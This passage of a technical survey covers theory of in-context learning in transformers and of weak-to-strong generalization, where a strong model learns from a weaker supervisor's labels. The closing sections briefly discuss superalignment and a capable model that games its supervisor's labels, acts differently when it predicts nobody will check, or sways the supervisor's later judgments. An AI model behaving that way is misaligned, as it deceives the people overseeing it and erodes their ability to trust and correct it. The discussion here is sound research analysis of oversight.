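With ten or more examples, the interpolator is ordinary least squares and recovers β exactly. It computes the inverse of XᵀX from each prompt and multiplies Xᵀy by it. The attention layer must use the same W for every prompt, so it can only correct for a typical XᵀX.

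This makes it puzzling that language models often need just a few examples. Li and colleagues suggest that relevant examples are more informative. If each example's input has correlation α with the query, as when a search system retrieves similar cases, the effective number of examples is about α²d + 1 times as large, or five times as large when d = 100 and α = 0.2.

Trained models matched these formulas closely in 20 dimensions. However, Li and colleagues trained each model from 20 or more starting points and reported the lowest error, so a typical training run may not match as closely.

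### Weighting the examples

A single gradient step weights all examples equally, which is a mistake if some of them belong to another task. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) studies gated linear attention, a family of models that includes Mamba and RWKV. These models keep a running summary of the prompt and multiply it by a gate before adding each new token. In the basic version, the gate is one number between 0 and 1. The weight of an example in the final prediction is the product of the gates applied after it, and one layer performs one gradient step on a weighted squared error.

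With standard Gaussian inputs, the best weights are proportional to

$$\omega^\star=(R+(d+\sigma^2+1)I)^{-1}r$$

where r lists the correlation of each example's task with the query's task, R contains the correlations among the examples' tasks, and σ² is the noise variance. Take 20 noiseless examples in ten dimensions, the first ten from an unrelated task and the last ten from the query's own task. With equal weights, the expected error is 7.6. A gate that closes between the two groups erases the first one and reduces the error to 5.2, the same as with the ten relevant examples alone.

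If the relevant examples come first, a single gate cannot help, because the weights can only stay level or rise toward the end of the prompt. The best choice is then to leave them equal, and the error remains 7.6. A separate gate for each coordinate removes this restriction. The gates also need a signal that the task has changed. Li and colleagues put a delimiter between tasks, and models trained without delimiters did worse. Their proofs cover only attention matrices of a restricted form.

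Oymak also co-authored *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024). Li and colleagues report that it found Mamba competitive with transformers of similar size on various in-context tasks. However, recurrent models are known to be weak at recalling particular items from a prompt. ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper by Oymak's group on a hybrid that adds convolution to the transformer.

### Updating the weights at test time

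Test-time training drops the rule that the weights stay fixed. It fine-tunes the model on labeled examples of the new task and then applies the updated model to the query. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analyzed one gradient step for one layer of linear attention. They kept n examples as context and used k more as practice queries with known answers. For noiseless, standard Gaussian data and large n and d, the step reduces the expected error by about

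$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{n+d}\right)^3\|\beta\|^2.$$

The update reduces error most when the context is short. When n = d/2, the pretrained layer's error is 0.67‖β‖². The update lowers it to 0.57‖β‖² with k = d/2 and to 0.47‖β‖² with k = 2d.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. Starting from W = 0, the same procedure gives 0.67‖β‖² with k = d/2 and 0.33‖β‖² with k = 2d, and it overtakes the pretrained start at k = 0.9d. One gradient step changes W by a rank-one matrix, which is enough to store a single task when W = 0 but not enough to correct the pretrained W completely. Gozeten and colleagues saw a similar crossover in a GPT-2 model when the new tasks differed from those in pretraining.

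They also tested TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by taking the labeled rows as its prompt. After test-time training, it was almost as accurate with 200 examples in the prompt as the original model was with 1,000. The shorter prompt reduces the compute needed for each prediction, but the method doesn't save labeled data, because test-time training itself used 1,000 examples. The training also ran for 50 iterations on each group of examples, so the one-step theory explains the result only loosely.

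### Learning from examples without labels

Many prompts could include plenty of unlabeled examples. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked when these help in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*. In their model, the inputs form two noisy clusters centered at μ and −μ, with labels 1 and −1, and a missing label appears in the prompt as 0.

One layer of linear attention gains nothing from the unlabeled examples. It estimates μ by averaging the labeled inputs, each multiplied by its label, and unlabeled examples contribute nothing because their label is set to 0. In the experiments with about ten labeled examples, adding as many as roughly 10,000 unlabeled ones did not change the accuracy.

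A second layer can use the first layer's estimate to guess the missing labels and then estimate μ again from all the examples. Each such round multiplies the estimate Xᵀy by XᵀX, so a deeper model can compute

$$\hat\mu=\sum_i a_i\,(X^\top X)^i X^\top y.$$

Repeated multiplication by XᵀX pulls the estimate toward the direction in which the data vary most, the line through the two cluster centers. Finding this line takes only unlabeled data, but determining which end is positive requires labels. The procedure resembles expectation-maximization, a classical method that alternates between guessing labels and refitting the model. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so the highest power can grow like 3ᴸ with L layers. Two layers already gave strong results.

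Li and colleagues turned this into a method for models such as TabPFN. They feed the model's soft predictions back in as labels over several rounds, checking the error on validation data, and report significant gains on real tabular datasets with few labels. Liu and Yang (2026) independently showed in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* that a multi-layer transformer can emulate expectation-maximization for more than two classes if it writes out intermediate steps.

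### Intermediate steps and parallel answers

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model worked steps as well as answers. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023) studied how this affects learning a random two-layer neural network from a prompt. The network turns d inputs into k hidden values and then into one output. If the prompt includes only inputs and outputs, the model needs at least on the order of kd examples, roughly the number of unknown weights. If the prompt also includes the hidden values and the model outputs its own hidden values before answering, on the order of max(k, d) examples are enough. For d = k = 20, ignoring constants, that means 20 examples are enough instead of at least 400.

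Splitting the problem by layer reduces the number of examples needed. For each layer, attention filters the prompt, keeping only that layer's inputs and outputs. The model then learns the layer by gradient descent, feeds its result back into the prompt and moves on to the next. Learning each hidden value is a separate regression on d inputs, and all k regressions can use the same examples. The theorem shows that a transformer that can do this exists, given a component that already performs gradient descent, but not that training finds one.

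In another experiment, Li and colleagues built deep linear networks whose layers came from a fixed list of matrices. With chain-of-thought, the model memorized the list during pretraining and could identify every layer from a single demonstration. Without chain-of-thought, the model would have had to memorize every combination of layers, and it did no better than linear regression.

A prompt can also contain examples of several tasks, such as translating some words into French and others into Spanish. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which Oymak coauthored, found that pretrained language models can solve distinct tasks simultaneously from such examples. Larger models predicted the distribution of tasks more accurately. Inside the models, the vectors representing the separate tasks appeared to mix.

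A model that reasons in writing normally commits to one token at each step. In continuous chain of thought, it instead passes a vector to the next step, and this vector can combine several possibilities. Oymak and his coauthors argue in a 2026 paper that this "Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning", to quote its title in ML Anthology. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by another group, explains how this can work for deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. A two-layer transformer can solve this task in D continuous steps, where D is the longest distance between two points, because each vector can represent many search paths at once. In experiments, a two-layer model that reasoned this way did better than a 12-layer one that reasoned in ordinary tokens.

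### Do language models run gradient descent?

Any transformer maps prompts to predictors by definition, since f_S(x) is another name for TF(S, x). The claim that this map is gradient descent could be wrong. The proofs establish it for small linear models trained on regression problems, whereas language models learn from text.

One difficulty is that in-context learning can work even when the labels in the prompt are incorrect, as Li and colleagues note in their paper on unlabeled data. If the labels were random, Xᵀy would be pure noise, and a gradient step would do no better than guessing. A model that still answers correctly must already know the task and use the prompt to recognize it. This fits Xie and colleagues' account, summarized by Li, Rawat and Oymak, that language models infer a hidden concept the examples share. Extra layers only partly answer this objection, because they can fill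 in missing labels but still need enough correct ones.

The order of the examples also often changes a language model's answer, but it makes no difference to the one-step formula. In a language model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Li and colleagues showed in *Gating is Weighting* that, under this restriction, several layers of linear attention can perform a form of gradient descent in which order matters. Sensitivity to order therefore counts only against the simplest version of the claim.

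Even on linear regression, the algorithm may be something other than one gradient step. The 12-layer model in *Transformers as Algorithms* matched the best ridge regression, which one gradient step cannot do. It might have run many steps or used a faster method, and its error rates alone are not enough to tell which. Dai and colleagues, however, compared in-context learning in pretrained language models with explicit fine-tuning and, according to Li and colleagues, argued that attention applies something like gradient updates to the original model.

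It is still a hypothesis that large language models learn in context by gradient descent. The stability bound does not depend on this hypothesis, since it holds for any algorithm whose loss changes little when one example changes.

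## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In knowledge distillation, a model learns from labels produced by another, usually more capable, model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reversed these roles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were working on what OpenAI then called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Since no such systems existed, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the future system. They trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2 to test whether such poor labels could draw out abilities that GPT-4 already had from pretraining. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and about as well as GPT-3.5.

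That result can be compared with the teacher's performance or with that of the same student trained on true labels. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, its student 70%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%. The student has beaten its teacher and recovered half of the gap, but true labels would still have been better. The comparison with the teacher matters when nobody can supply better labels. Beating the student trained on true labels is a much stranger result, since it means that a teacher's mistakes or omissions are more useful than correct answers. Oymak's theorems are about this stranger result, while most other theories of weak-to-strong generalization are about beating the teacher.

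### What the student does to its teacher's weights

*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) studies linear models with p features. The true label of an input x is βᵀx plus noise. The teacher has its own weights b and labels n new inputs with bᵀx plus noise of variance σ². The student has more features than examples and learns the minimum-norm interpolator, so it fits the teacher's labels exactly. Ildiz and colleagues measure the student's excess risk against the true weights β.

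A minimum-norm student shrinks what it learns. If feature i has variance λᵢ, the student on average retains the share sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) of the teacher's weight on it, where the number τ makes the shares add up to n. High-variance features survive almost intact and low-variance features almost disappear. With Ω = (Σsᵢ²)/n, the excess risk is approximately

$$R=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(s_ib_i-\beta_i)^2+\frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i(1-s_i)^2b_i^2\Big).$$

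The first sum measures how far the shrunken weights are from the true ones. The second part comes from whatever in the labels the student can't attribute to the right feature, including the label noise and the part of the teacher's signal lost to shrinkage. Because the student must fit the labels exactly, it spreads this remainder over all the features, where it acts as extra noise.

For Gaussian inputs, the true risk differs from this formula by more than ε with probability at most Cp·exp(−pε⁴/C). The proof relies on a later refinement of the Gaussian min-max theorem from Oymak's Caltech years. The guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes, since for ε = 0.1, pε⁴/C only reaches 1 when p is 10,000 times C. In simulations with 500 features, however, the formula matched the measured errors well.

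### The teacher that helps most

If the teacher knew the true weights, should it simply use them? Usually not. Minimizing the formula one feature at a time gives the best ratio of the teacher's weight to the true weight:

$$\frac{b_i}{\beta_i}=\frac{s_i}{s_i^2+(1-s_i)^2\,\Omega/(1-\Omega)}$$

This ratio is above 1 exactly when sᵢ > Ω. The best teacher amplifies the strong features because the student will shrink them, and it shrinks the weak ones because the student would turn most of their signal into noise.

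The weak teacher in the paper is a restricted version of this, with the correct weights on the features it keeps and zero weight on the rest. Omitting feature i changes its contribution to the student's risk from λᵢβᵢ²(1 − sᵢ)²/(1 − Ω) to its whole signal, λᵢβᵢ². This lowers the risk when (1 − sᵢ)² > 1 − Ω, so the best omitting teacher drops exactly the features that meet this condition.

The advantage over true labels disappears in two cases. When there are more examples than features, least squares no longer shrinks anything, so any deviation from the true weights passes to the student. When all features have equal variance, the student shrinks them by the same factor, and the best ratio is 1. Adding a ridge penalty to the student changes τ but not the rest of the analysis.

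Take variances of i⁻², infinitely many features and n = 200 examples. Then Ω is about 1/2 and sᵢ is 1/2 near feature 127.

| Feature | Share the student retains | Optimal teacher's weight relative to the true weight | Best omitting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | keeps it |
| 50 | 0.87 | 1.13 | keeps it |
| 82 | 0.71 | 1.21 | keeps it |
| 127 | 0.50 | 1.00 | keeps it |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.49 | drops it |
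| 400 | 0.09 | 0.11 | drops it |

The optimal teacher amplifies roughly the first 127 features, and the best teacher that only omits features keeps roughly the first 198. Both numbers are proportional to n, the number of examples the student trains on, so halving n cuts each by about half.

Now suppose the signal λᵢβᵢ² is i⁻¹·⁵ and the labels have no noise. The student's error is about 0.29 with true labels, 0.18 with the optimal teacher and 0.19 with the best teacher that only omits features. Omitting features therefore gives nearly all of the possible benefit.

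The omitting teacher's own error, however, is only about 0.14, which is lower than its student's, even though that student has lower error than one trained on true labels. Every omitting teacher of this kind has lower error than its student, because the student's error in the formula includes all of the teacher's missing signal plus a term for imperfect learning. This is the reverse of what happened with GPT-2 and GPT-4, and it isn't weak-to-strong generalization by the usual definition. The teacher is weak only in having fewer features. It would need unlimited data to learn the correct weights on them, so the comparison with true labels at "the same data budget" counts only the student's examples. Ildiz and colleagues also derive a risk formula for a teacher trained on a finite sample, and it agreed with simulations in 100 dimensions.

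### Why the scaling exponent stays the same

Ildiz and colleagues show that a better teacher's advantage doesn't grow with the amount of data, n. When the variances fall as i^(−α) and the signal as i^(−β), with both exponents above 1, the student's error falls as n^(−(β−1)) if β < 2α + 1 and as n^(−2α) if β > 2α + 1. These exponents are the same whether the labels are true or come from the optimal teacher or the best omitting teacher.

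In the example, α = 2 and β = 1.5, so the error falls as n^(−0.5), and four times as many examples halve it, whichever labels the student gets. The optimal teacher's labels reduce the error by 38%, about as much as 2.6 times as many true labels would, both at n = 200 and at much larger n. That could be a considerable saving in practice, but it is a constant factor and doesn't change the exponent.

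The scaling result is less secure than the risk theorem. The theorem requires variances bounded away from zero, which rules out infinitely many features with variances of i⁻², so Ildiz and colleagues use its formula as an estimate in that case. They also make an assumption that matters a great deal, that the label noise shrinks at least as fast as the rest of the error.

### Small teachers on CIFAR-10

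Ildiz and colleagues tested real teachers on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in Oymak's label-noise experiments. They trained three-layer convolutional networks with 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters as teachers, then used the teachers' predictions to fine-tune ResNet-50, a much larger pretrained image network. Each student was more accurate on test images than its teacher, but less accurate than a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the true labels.

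So the experiment reproduced the pattern Burns and colleagues found rather than the one in the theorem. Ildiz and colleagues attribute this to the small networks not selecting features in the way the theory requires. That is plausible, but they did not test it by building a teacher that does. The teachers' training is also a reason to discount the students' advantage over them. The teachers had been trained with true labels on the same images they later labeled for the students, so those labels were probably more accurate than the teachers' test accuracy suggests.

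### How can a student beat its teacher?

One explanation is that the student can't, or doesn't, copy the teacher's mistakes. Ildiz and colleagues attribute versions of this idea to Charikar and colleagues (2024) and Lang and colleagues (2024). Charikar and colleagues relate the student's gain over the teacher to the misfit, which is the disagreement between the two after training. For example, if the truth is at (0, 0) in the plane, the teacher is at (3, 4), and the student can choose only points on the horizontal axis, the point closest to the teacher is (3, 0). The student's squared error is 9 and the teacher's is 25. The difference, 16, equals the squared distance between student and teacher. A student flexible enough to match the teacher everywhere would gain nothing.

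Ildiz and colleagues contrast this with their own student, which reproduces every label it receives, including the wrong ones. It can still do well on new inputs because it spreads the errors thinly over many unimportant directions, which is called benign overfitting.

Early stopping can also help a student outperform its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't require a student like GPT-4. Both of its models are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and the teacher is weaker because it has fewer units. As in Oymak's work on wrong labels, early stopping helps because gradient descent learns some components much faster than others. By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with eigenvalue ψ. At t = 10, that is almost all of a component with eigenvalue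 1 but less than 10% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. If the truth lies in the fast components and the teacher's errors are spread over the slow ones, a student stopped early learns the truth without most of the errors.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large this gain can be. With the target function scaled to have size 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. For ReLU networks and a target of a single degree of complexity, stopping training at a suitable time brings the student's error to that order of magnitude. In 100 dimensions, for example, a teacher with 1,000 units has an error on the order of 0.1 on a linear target, and its student's error is on the order of 0.01. These formulas rest on an approximation that they did not prove for ReLU networks,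 although it matched their simulations closely.

The gain depends on stopping training at the right time. That time depends on the complexity of the target and the teacher's error, and a supervisor without true labels knows neither. If training continues indefinitely, the student becomes a copy of its teacher. A target that mixes simple and complex components may need a different stopping time for each, and the gain can then be smaller than quadratic. Weak labels also cannot beat true labels in this model, because the student is infinitely wide, has unlimited data and would eventually learn the target exactly from true labels.

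Both mechanisms seem to occur in networks that learn their own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes a linear convolutional teacher and a two-layer nonlinear student. When data is scarce, the student overfits the teacher's labels, and the amount of data determines whether this is benign or harmful. When data is abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues too long. *What Makes a Strong Model?* returns to linear regression and describes the student as a filter for the noise left by the teacher's optimization. I don't expect any one of these accounts to explain every case, because they start from teachers with different defects.

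### Do the improved scaling laws contradict Oymak's limit?

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student's error can fall with a better exponent than its teacher's. Marco Mondelli is a senior author of both this paper and the earlier one with Oymak. Wu and colleagues contrast their result with the limit in the earlier paper, but they compare the student with its teacher, whereas Oymak's limit compares the student with the same student trained on true labels.

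Their models also use random features, with a ridge penalty and label noise that stays constant as n grows. For variances of i⁻² and a signal of i⁻¹·⁵, as in the example above, their formulas give the following rates when the models have at least n features and the students get n labeled inputs.

| Model | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Barely regularized | True, with noise | does not fall |
| Well regularized | True, with noise | falls as n^(−1/3) |
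| Well regularized | From a barely regularized teacher | falls as n^(−1/3) |
| Barely regularized | From a well-regularized teacher | falls as n^(−1/3) |

A barely regularized teacher fits the noise and never improves, but a well-regularized student can average that noise out and do much better than the teacher. However, the same model would have reached the same rate from the true labels, and Wu and colleagues prove that no student scales better than an optimally tuned teacher. Improvement also requires the teacher to be what they call "richer" than the student, meaning that it fits more of the fine detail in its data, which makes weak-to-strong an odd name.

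The two papers don't contradict each other, but the table shows how much Oymak's limit depends on its noise assumption. A barely regularized student trained on noisy true labels doesn't improve as n grows, but one trained on a well-tuned teacher's labels improves steadily because the teacher has already removed most of the noise. The teacher's labels therefore give a better exponent than the true labels do. Ildiz and colleagues exclude this case by letting the noise shrink with n. With variances of i⁻² and constant noise, their own formula would leave an error of about σ² however many examples the student had.

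### Supervisors who are wrong in a consistent way

Human supervisors can be wrong about important features as well as omit weak ones. If the omitting teacher from the example also gives the first feature half its true weight, the risk formula puts the student's error at 0.44, up about 0.25 from 0.19 and well above the 0.29 from true labels. The error rises this much because the student retains over 99.9% of whatever weight the teacher puts on that feature. More data doesn't help, because the student only learns the mistake more exactly. Early stopping doesn't help either, just as it couldn't correct a cluster that a labeler got entirely wrong.

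These models are even less suited to describing a student that games its labels. A capable language model might learn which answers its supervisor approves of, including wrong ones, and produce those. The linear student can show a simple form of this problem: if the inputs contain a strong feature that predicts the supervisor's mistakes, the student will learn to use it. But the formula does not cover a model that behaves differently when it predicts that nobody will check its answers. Nor does it cover a model that influences the supervisor's later judgments, because the teacher fixes its labels in advance.

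The experiments in these papers don't settle how current language models behave under weak supervision, because Ildiz and colleagues used an image classifier, and Wu and colleagues checked their formulas on synthetic data and handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues also cite empirical work from 2025 by Busbridge and colleagues, who measured how a student's performance depends on how compute is divided between teacher and student, and by Engels and colleagues, who studied related scaling questions for oversight.
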